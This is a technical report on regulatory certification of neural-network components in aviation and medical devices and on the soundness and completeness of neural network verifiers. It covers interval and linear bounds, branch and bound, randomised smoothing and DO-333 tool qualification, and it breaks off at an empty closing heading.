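# Soundness requirements for certifying machine-learning components in aviation and medical devices

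## How aircraft and medical devices are approved, and where learned components do not fit

Certification is how an authority determines whether a product is safe enough to use. In aviation and medicine, it was developed for mechanical parts, electronics and hand-written software. Manufacturers now also want to use *learned components*, which are parts, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A network might find the runway in a camera image or mark a possible tumour on a scan.

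Researchers have built programs called verifiers, which try to prove mathematically that a neural network has some stated property. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Whether aircraft and medical device rules require such proofs depends first on how the rules work. They mostly set how safe the product must be and how carefully its maker must work, and leave the choice of method fairly open.

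### Who judges the evidence

In the United States, the main Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation for airliner equipment and systems is Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires that any failure that could destroy the aircraft be extremely improbable and never result from a single fault. The regulation does not specify how a manufacturer must show this. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable method, but it is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another.

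A method that an authority accepts in this way is a *means of compliance*. For software, the usual one is DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises the European equivalent, ED-12C from the standards organisation EUROCAE, in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). This guidance document on airborne software is also optional. An applicant who prefers a different method has to show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA has to approve it for that product.

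*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how aircraft are certified. The authority consults the manufacturer and fixes the *certification basis*, meaning the regulations that apply plus any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance. The authority approves a whole aircraft or engine and does not certify the software separately. In the United States, engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturer do much of the day-to-day checking. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, though these engineers may also know the system better than an outsider would.

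Medical devices are approved in a similar way, but by different organisations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence itself and requires more of it for riskier devices. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets general requirements for safety and performance. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a *notified body* examines the maker's documentation and quality system and issues a certificate. Notified bodies are auditing organisations, often private companies, designated by a member state. No central European agency approves devices the way EASA approves aircraft.

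Software can be a medical device in its own right. Kaestner's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* summarises the European definition, which lists software alongside instruments and apparatus. IEC 62304, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the usual reference for medical software in Europe and the United States. It has roughly the same role as DO-178C in aviation.

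### How the severity of a failure sets the rigour

In aviation, engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and sort these failures into five classes by the severity of their consequences. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and how much rigour the software behind the function normally needs.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
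|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

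The probabilities are averages over the whole fleet, and the FAA treats them as aids to judgment. A calculation that meets the target is some evidence, but it may not be enough. For minor failures, the figure is only for reference and no calculation is required.

Rushby reconstructs the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways of failing catastrophically. If none of those hundred failures is to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a probability of at most roughly 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹, per hour. The figure has not changed, although fleets are now much larger and fly more, so the calculation no longer quite works.

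This arithmetic suits parts that break at random, such as a valve that sticks or a chip that burns out, because engineers can estimate how often that happens. Software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the start and shows up when an input triggers it. The FAA therefore distinguishes a *failure*, after which a part no longer works as intended, from an *error*, which includes any mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures.

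Exhaustive testing or direct inspection can find the errors in simple equipment, but complex equipment has too many states to test, so the authorities accept *development assurance* for it. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a non-binding memorandum, defines this as all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Mechanical systems that tests can fully verify do not need development assurance.

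The assurance level, from A down to E, sets how much of this work the developers must do. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for Level A, 69 for Level B and 62 for Level C. The larger difference between Levels A and B is in independent checking. Someone outside the development team must take part in meeting 33 of the objectives at Level A, compared with 21 at Level B.

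IEC 62304 also classifies medical software by the harm it could cause, but its letters run in the opposite order. In a simplified version from the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, Class A means no injury is possible, Class B means no serious injury is possible, and Class C means death or serious injury is possible. Ventilator control software belongs in Class C, as does any software the manufacturer has not classified. The standard requires more documentation and testing for higher classes.

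The IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made the classification depend on risk, so a safeguard outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off, can lower the class. Manufacturers must still assume when classifying that the software will fail. The standard sets no failure-rate target such as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, the upper one covering the old B and C. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The Johner Institute reports that some members of the German committee want to let manufacturers reintroduce B and C within the upper level, so the three classes may remain in use after they are officially dropped.

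### An assurance level is not a failure rate

A software level prescribes a process, while the failure rates associated with it apply to aircraft functions. A reader of the table above could easily conclude that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The table that Rapita Systems publishes is even easier to misread this way, because it prints a failure rate directly beside each software level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the warning in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

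The reliability researchers Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood have argued for giving software a failure rate. They accept that a program always fails on the same input in the same circumstances, but argue that its failures can be treated as random because nobody knows when that input will arrive. Daniels and Tudor give the counterexample of a counter that wraps round to zero after 65,535 steps. The program runs perfectly 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run, but nobody could have predicted this from statistics on the earlier runs.

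Even if Ladkin and Littlewood are right, testing alone could hardly establish the failure rates that aviation needs. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts statistical evidence, but it suggests 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure to reach 99% confidence at its highest safety level, which is about half a million years for a single machine.

The targets concern how often failures occur, while the software objectives concern correctness, and higher levels require more evidence of it. Rushby calls this a conundrum and favours an answer that goes back to Littlewood and others. On this account, the claim about a Level A program is that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. More evidence of correctness makes perfection more probable, and the probability of perfection gives a bound on the probability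 of failure. A perfect program does what the requirements should have specified, so a program can satisfy every written requirement and still be imperfect. Rushby holds that most software errors begin in the requirements. A proof about a neural network is limited in the same way, because it can establish only the property that someone wrote down, not that it was the right property.

### Why trained weights break the trace

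Conventional software assurance depends on *traceability*. Developers derive software requirements from each system requirement and link them to the design, specific lines of code and tests. For example, if fuel must flow from one tank to another when the second runs low, a reviewer can find the code that implements this requirement and the tests that check it. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements, and if they find code with no matching requirement, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

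In Level A testing, developers derive the tests from the requirements but measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the branches of the code. Rushby points out that this also forces developers to write requirements nearly as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no requirement explains.

Now suppose a neural network controls the fuel. The program that runs the network is short, mostly multiplications and additions, and a reviewer can trace it fairly easily. But the network's behaviour is determined by its *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs fit the examples. There may be millions of weights, and many of them contribute to every output. No particular group of weights implements the rule about the low tank.

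Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the consequences of machine learning for certification from the point of view of two helicopter makers and an avionics company. Engineers no longer write down the intended behaviour in full, because part of it emerges from the training data. A person cannot read the weights and link them to requirements. Developers also learn almost nothing from coverage measurements, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage.

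In 2019, SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence. Its first product was a statement of concerns, which SAE published as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee reviewed whether the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own.

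The committee later summarized the problem in a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Conventional assurance relies on a design that people made for others to understand and on code that they can trace to the system's intended function, but a trained model provides neither. The target publication date for the standard intended to fill this gap has slipped from June 2026, given in the presentation, to 31 December 2026, given on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the standard as a draft.

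A learned component's wrong outputs are also hard to classify as either failures or errors. When a network misreads one image in a thousand, no hardware has failed. The network may also be exactly the one its developers meant to train, which makes the misreading hard to describe as an implementation mistake. Its error rate on test data can be measured, but that rate is not equivalent to a valve's failure rate in a safety calculation, because it describes only the test data. A network with a low average error rate on clear days could still be wrong on every foggy approach.

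### The design domain and two meanings of "certified"

Much depends on where a learned component will operate. Engineers describe this with an *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of conditions and input values for which they have designed the component and an authority approves it. Bezzecchi and colleagues recount that when Collins Aerospace sought the FAA's agreement for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, it set out the network's ODD in its opening paper.

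The idea has a precedent, since aircraft equipment has always had to work throughout the operating conditions approved for the aircraft, including turbulence and lightning. For a component that takes in a few numbers, such as weight, altitude and temperature, an ODD can be little more than a list of ranges. An ODD is harder to define for a component that takes in camera images. A pilot can understand "daylight, light rain, a paved runway", but that description does not specify the definite set of pixel values that a verifier needs.

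"Certified" means different things in aviation and in neural network verification. In aviation, a certified product is one that an authority has approved. In neural network verification, a *certified region* is a set of inputs over which a verifier has proved some property of the network. The region may be a tiny neighbourhood around one photograph. Neither kind of certification implies the other, since a network can have thousands of certified regions without being approved, and an authority can approve a product without seeing any proofs.

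A manufacturer that wants to use proofs to gain approval needs to know whether the rules require the proof to be sound or accept a method that is usually right. It also needs to know whether anything has to be complete. The FAA already expects requirements to be complete, meaning that nothing is missing, whereas researchers call a verifier complete if it can eventually prove every true property. Finally, because a proof covers only the inputs it was given, the manufacturer needs to know how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the certified regions have to cover.

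## Sound and complete proofs about a neural network

A verifier can only work on a question stated in mathematical terms. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, build that question from the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Together these form a *verification query*, which asks whether

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

For an image classifier, X could contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y could contain every output in which "runway" gets the highest score. For a controller, Y could contain all commands within a safe limit.

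A tiny network is enough to show how verifiers work. It takes one number x between −1 and 1 and has two neurons. Each neuron applies a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds the results:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x).

If x is 0.4, the neurons produce 0.4 and 0. If x is −0.4, they produce 0 and 0.4. The network's output y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1 for inputs in the interval [−1, 1]. The claim to prove is that y ≤ 1.5 for all these inputs, so X is [−1, 1] and Y contains all numbers up to 1.5. This claim is easy to check by hand, so it is easy to tell when a method goes wrong.

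### Three verdicts and two guarantees

A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Writing V(f, X, Y) for its verdict, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two guarantees in essentially this way:

*Sound*: if V(f, X, Y) = "holds", then f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

*Complete*: if f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X, then V(f, X, Y) = "holds".

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it reports every property that holds. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "holds" is complete.

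Sampling is a more realistic example of a method that is complete but not sound. Suppose an engineer tests the small network at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and accepts any claim that holds at all three points. The outputs are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the engineer would accept the claim that y ≤ 0.7. That claim is false because y is 1 when x is 1, and it fails on 30% of the input range. Szász and colleagues make the same point about any search for counterexamples that returns "holds" when it finds none. Such a search accepts every true claim, because a true claim has no counterexamples, but it also accepts false claims whose counterexamples it missed.

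Liu and colleagues define "complete" more strictly, also requiring that a verifier never return "unknown" and that every "violated" result be correct. Under the weaker definition, a complete verifier could return "unknown" for a false claim. Both definitions assume unlimited time, so a complete verifier can still time out in practice.

For an approver, unsoundness is a more serious problem than incompleteness, because a false "holds" looks the same as a genuine proof in the safety argument. A missed proof mostly affects the manufacturer, who may have to use more computing time, retrain the network or ask for approval over a narrower domain. A false "violated" is easy to catch, because the verifier should supply an input that violates the property, and anyone can run the network on it.

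The annual competition for these tools also penalises errors heavily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct verdict scored 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout scored zero, and a wrong verdict lost 150. When tools disagreed, the tool reporting a violation had to produce a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network.

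### Bounding the output

The cheapest sound method is *interval bound propagation*. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. In the example:

1. x lies in [−1, 1], so −x also lies in [−1, 1].
2. A ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1], so each neuron's output lies in [0, 1].
3. The sum of two numbers in [0, 1] lies in [0, 2].

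The claim was y ≤ 1.5, and the upper bound is 2, so the verdict is "unknown". The bound is correct but too loose. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, so it allows both to produce 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. In a deep network this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps some of that dependence. For each neuron, the verifier works with straight lines above and below the ReLU's graph instead of two fixed numbers. If the value z entering a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph lies on or below the line joining its endpoints:

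relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) combines this upper limit with the lower limits relu(z) ≥ 0 and relu(z) ≥ z. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. The verifier adds these two inequalities, x cancels, and the result is y ≤ 1. This proves the claim, and no tighter upper bound is possible.

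Linear bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true property. Suppose that both neurons received x and the network subtracted the second output from the first. The result would always be 0. But the verifier bounds each neuron separately, so at x = 0 it has to allow for a first output of 0.5 and a second output of 0, and it could not prove that the result stays below 0.4.

Neither method is complete, but both are sound as long as the program allows for its own rounding errors, because every step then encloses all the values that the network can produce.

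### Splitting the problem

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the input range into smaller pieces and try again. In the example, it splits at x = 0. On the right half, x lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0], so the second neuron always produces 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. The left half works the same way with the neurons swapped. Interval bounds now prove y ≤ 1.5 on both halves, which together cover the whole input range, so the verdict is "holds".

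*Branch and bound* automates this. Bunel and colleagues first rewrite the property so that one number, the margin, must stay positive. Here the margin is 1.5 − y. The verifier keeps a list of pieces still to settle and repeats these steps:

1. It takes a piece from the list and computes a sound lower bound on the margin there. If the bound is positive, no counterexample can lie in that piece, and the verifier discards it.
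2. Otherwise, it runs the network on some actual input from the piece. If the margin is negative, that input is a counterexample and the verdict is "violated".
3. If neither test settles the matter, it splits the piece and puts the parts back on the list.

When the list is empty, the verdict is "holds". The bounds can be crude, but they have to be sound on every piece, and the pieces have to cover all of X.

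A verifier can split the input range, as above, or split a ReLU into its two *phases*, active (the input passes through) and inactive (the output is zero). Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting works well for small networks with few inputs but often fails on larger ones. An image has thousands of inputs, so halving the range of one pixel rarely helps much.

Splitting ReLUs can also make the method complete, because a network has finitely many of them and, with every phase fixed, computes a linear function on the piece that remains. *Linear programming*, the standard technique for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, can then find the exact minimum of the margin on that piece. However, n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Branch and bound is practical only because good bounds usually let the verifier discard large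 groups of combinations at once.

Most of the leading tools use some version of this. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, which it combines with branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses integer programming for smaller networks.

### Exact encodings

A manufacturer can also translate the whole query into constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. The constraints describe the network, the allowed inputs and the negation of the claim, here y > 1.5. A solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that there is none, the claim holds.

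*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers handle logic and arithmetic together. For them, a ReLU with input x and output a becomes "if x ≥ 0 then a = x, otherwise a = 0". *Integer programming* solvers need inequalities, so each ReLU gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron in the example, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ δ and a ≤ x + 1 − δ.

These inequalities force a to equal x if δ is 1 and to equal 0 if δ is 0. With two neurons, the solver has four switch settings to check, and none of them allows y to exceed 1, so the claim holds. If the solver lets δ take fractional values, adding the last two inequalities gives 2a ≤ x + 1, which is the linear bound from before. The linear bound is therefore a relaxation of the exact problem, which is hard because each switch must be 0 or 1.

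Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a method for linear programming, by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then repairing the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it several times.

Their running example computes the same function as the network above. They ask whether an x in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. It then adjusts the first neuron's output, that neuron's input and finally x, and reaches the solution x = 0.5 without splitting.

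In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers on eight simple queries about collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each, while two of the general solvers solved none, even with four hours per query. Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex method is sound and complete, but noted that their program's floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee soundness.

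The table shows each method's verdict on the true claim y ≤ 1.5 and the false claim y ≤ 0.7, assuming exact arithmetic and enough time.

| Method | y ≤ 1.5 (true) | y ≤ 0.7 (false) | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds alone | Holds | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound over ReLU phases | Holds | Violated | Yes | Yes |
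| Exact SMT or integer encoding | Holds | Violated | Yes | Yes |
| Testing x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | Holds | Holds (wrong) | No | Yes |

### Why exact verification is hard

No known method is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, and probably none exists, because deciding whether some allowed input violates a property is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

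Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The proof has two halves.

One half of the NP-completeness proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess a counterexample and check it by running the network, but they didn't limit how many digits the counterexample might need, so the check might not be quick. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which leaves a linear program that computers can solve quickly.

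The other half shows that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, by turning a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ (a "not" replaces x by 1 − x), it computes

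1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the three literals is true and 0 if all are false. It adds up these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs satisfy every clause. Determining whether the network can reach that total therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

The inputs are real numbers, though, so a component must restrict them to 0 and 1. The one Katz and colleagues designed also allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Apart from the shifts by a half, this is the same small network as in the worked example.

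Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but this helps little with networks that have thousands of them.

Having only a few inputs may not make an aviation network much easier to verify. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and a verifier can check these regions one by one. For ℓ layers, at most n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions grows roughly like n^((ℓ−1)d). With one hidden layer of 100 neurons and five inputs, that is on the order of 10¹⁰. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no general method can do essentially better than this brute force, assuming the *exponential time hypothesis*, a widely used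 but unproved conjecture about the difficulty of 3SAT. Approximating a network's largest output to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. But a manufacturer can't know in advance whether its own network will be easy to verify.

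Complexity theory also explains why it is harder to check that a property holds than that it is violated. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) places the question of whether a property always holds in *coNP*, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a proof that is short and quick to check. Here, that proof is a counterexample. Unless NP and coNP are equal, some true properties have no such proof, so an approver has to examine a long one or trust the verifier.

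### Can a statistical guarantee be sound?

All the sound methods so far need access to the weights, and they struggle with very large networks. *Randomised smoothing* avoids both problems by adding random noise to the input and measuring how often the network's answer changes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x.

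If f returns the top class with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, they prove that g keeps the same answer for every change to the image smaller than the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

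The theorem has an ordinary proof, and its conclusion is not statistical. But nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for p, which they put into the formula. If the limit isn't above one half, the procedure abstains. In most of their experiments, the chance of returning a radius that was too large was at most 0.1%. This kind of sampling is still the standard approach, and *RRISE* (2026) calls the result a "high probability radius".

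This procedure is not sound by the strict definition, because it can return "holds" for a false claim. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the term "probably sound" for statistical approaches to a related problem, and the term also fits this procedure. The error probability comes from the verifier's random draws, not from any assumption about which images will turn up, so the guarantee applies to each image separately, including an unusual one or one that an attacker chose.

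Making the error probability much smaller also requires only a moderate increase in samples. In the best case, where all n noisy copies get the same class, the lower limit on p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error probability. Reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ while keeping the same radius then takes three times as many samples. However, this 10⁻⁹ is the probability of a false certificate, which is unrelated to the rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

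A claim of "sound with probability 1 − α" can be useful if the developer is careful with it. At α = 0.001, a set of 10,000 certificates could contain about ten false ones on average. The stated guarantee no longer holds if the developer reruns the procedure on a difficult image until it succeeds and reports only the success. An approver would therefore need to know α, the number of certificates and the number of attempts.

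The certificate also covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. A product that relies on it has to run g, which requires new sampling for every prediction and adds another small chance of error. Rounding is a further complication, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) explicitly does not claim floating-point soundness.

Estimating robustness by drawing random inputs from X supports a weaker claim than a proof does. In the worked example, y ≤ 0.999 fails on one thousandth of the input range, and 1,000 random samples would miss all the failures about 37% of the time. If 3,000 samples turn up no violation, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of inputs violate the property, provided that real inputs follow the sampling distribution. The 4.6 billion failure-free hours in IEC 61508 come from the same arithmetic. Sampling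 can validly bound how common failures are, but no finite number of random samples can establish that the property holds for every input in a continuous range.

Some newer methods average over inputs as well. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the slow smoothing certificate with a faster test calibrated on a sample of typical inputs. They explicitly give up soundness for speed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 56% of images passed their test at a small radius, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing, but the test needed one run of the network per certificate instead of 1,950.

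They guarantee that, on average, the test approves at most 5% of inputs whose predictions an attacker has changed. The average is taken over future inputs and the choice of calibration sample, so the guarantee does not apply to any particular input, class or group. Like an error rate on test data, this average can hide failures on every foggy approach if fog is rare, so calling the test sound would mislead an approver.

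## Existing standards that require sound formal methods

Aviation already has one standard that requires formal methods to be sound. DO-333, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-216, is a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving that it has certain properties. Neural network verifiers also use formal methods, but DO-333 was drafted with hand-written programs in mind.

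Before the DO-333 supplement, a manufacturer who wanted to replace a test with a proof had to justify the proof to the authority as an "alternative method". *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) explains that DO-333 lets manufacturers earn *certification credit* without that justification. Credit means that the authority counts the proof as evidence for one of the objectives in DO-178C.

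### What DO-333 requires of a proof

Brown, Delseny and colleagues set out the draft rules in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper on the drafting group's work. They define a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model, a definition the published standard kept. A model is formal if its notation has an exact mathematical meaning. An analysis is formal only if it is sound, meaning it "never asserts a property to be true when it may not be true".

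This is essentially the guarantee that researchers expect of a sound neural network verifier. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques known as formal methods are unsound, but those earn no credit. A developer who offers a formal analysis as evidence has to do three things:

1. Verify that every notation in the analysis has a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
2. Justify the soundness of each analysis method.
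3. Describe and justify every assumption, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data.

None of these standards requires the verifier to be complete. Brown and colleagues accept that a *model checker*, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a model, may return no result when the model is too large.

A sound analysis can still prove the wrong property, so developers must also show, by review or analysis, that the formal statement of a requirement is a *conservative representation* of the version written in ordinary language. This means the formal statement must demand at least as much as the original.

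Suppose that a requirement applies to a set R of inputs and permits a set P of outputs. The verification query uses the sets X and Y. It is conservative if

X ⊇ R and Y ⊆ P.

A proof that f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X then also proves that f(x) ∈ P for every x ∈ R. Suppose fuel must flow into a tank at 10 to 20 litres a minute whenever the tank holds less than 100 litres. A proof that the flow stays between 12 and 18 litres a minute whenever the tank holds less than 120 litres would be conservative. A proof that covers only levels below 80 litres would not be conservative, even if the verifier is sound. Brown and colleagues warn that conservativeness may be difficult to establish if the requirement's ordinary wording and its formal statement differ too much.

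A proof about source code raises a similar problem because the aircraft runs the translated version, so the developer has to show that the translation preserves the property. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an informational paper from the standard's user group, states that the objective for the formal method itself also applies when developers analyse the translated code directly. DO-333 sets further conditions on what the proofs must cover. Its drafters expected formal analysis to replace tests for some properties, such as a program's longest possible running time, but wrote that testing would always remain mandatory for the code that runs on the aircraft.

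A manufacturer needs to comply with DO-333 only if it plans to use formal analysis as verification evidence. Writing its requirements in a formal notation does not make compliance necessary. It can also use an unsound tool to find bugs, as long as it claims no credit under DO-333 when the tool finds none. Aviation rules therefore require soundness only when a manufacturer wants a formal proof to count as verification evidence.

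### Why the verifier itself needs evidence

The second duty on the list concerns the method, but the program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. If a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds and the developer has dropped the corresponding tests, the error may go undetected. DO-178C therefore requires developers to *qualify* a tool if it replaces or reduces a check and nobody verifies its output separately. Qualifying a tool means showing that its output can be trusted, and a companion standard, DO-330, describes how to do this.

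DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what a mistake in the tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so it needs TQL-1 when it produces Level A software. A verifier can only miss an existing error, so TQL-5 is usually enough. However, the verifier needs TQL-4 if the developer of Level A or B software uses its results to skip another activity. For instance, the developer might use a proof that a program never divides by zero to justify leaving out the code that guards against it.

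At TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool must do in the project and tests it in the environment where engineers will use it. The developer needs no evidence of how the tool's makers built it. At TQL-4, the developer must also write requirements for the tool's functions and check those requirements. The requirements at TQL-1 are nearly as rigorous as those for Level A flight software.

Tests of this kind are weak evidence of soundness. If a verifier wrongly returns "holds" on one query in 10,000, a suite of 500 test queries drawn from the same mix would miss the fault about 95% of the time. The mathematical argument that DO-333 requires doesn't rule out such faults either, because it covers the method and not every line of the program. Reluplex, for example, is a sound method, but rounding in the program that implements it can still cause errors.

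According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, formal tools had rarely been qualified in aviation when DO-333 appeared, so NASA, encouraged by the FAA, funded two studies between 2014 and 2016. Both simulated a qualification, and neither ended with an authority accepting a tool for a real aircraft.

The *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, describes a study that Kestrel Technology led with Honeywell and a smaller research company. The team treated soundness as a separate, theoretical subject and assessed the issues it raises for three categories of tool before simulating any qualification. Their two test cases were Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, which uses *abstract interpretation*. This technique replaces a program's exact behaviour with a simpler description that includes all of it. Interval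 bounds on a neural network work the same way.

Researchers have also investigated how to reduce the risk when developers connect several formal tools in a chain. A chain is only as trustworthy as its least reliable tool, because if one tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the next stage uses that result as an assumption.

Rockwell Collins led the other study, on the open-source model checker Kind 2. In one case study, the team produced a conventional qualification package. In the second, it had Kind 2 write out a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues report in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that it is feasible to qualify this checker instead of the model checker. If a bug makes Kind 2 wrongly report that a property holds, a checker that works correctly will reject the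 certificate. A checker can also be much simpler than the program that searches for the proof.

The Rockwell Collins approach is more promising for neural networks, whose verifiers are large programs with complicated numerical code. For conventional software, satisfying the soundness rule has become fairly routine. *Tool Qualification*, a page by the vendor MathWorks, advertises a kit containing plans, requirements and test cases for the company's tools, plus references on the soundness of their formal techniques. An aircraft maker can buy much of the paperwork, but its engineers may not understand it. The organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, wrote that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well.

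### A standard written for neural networks

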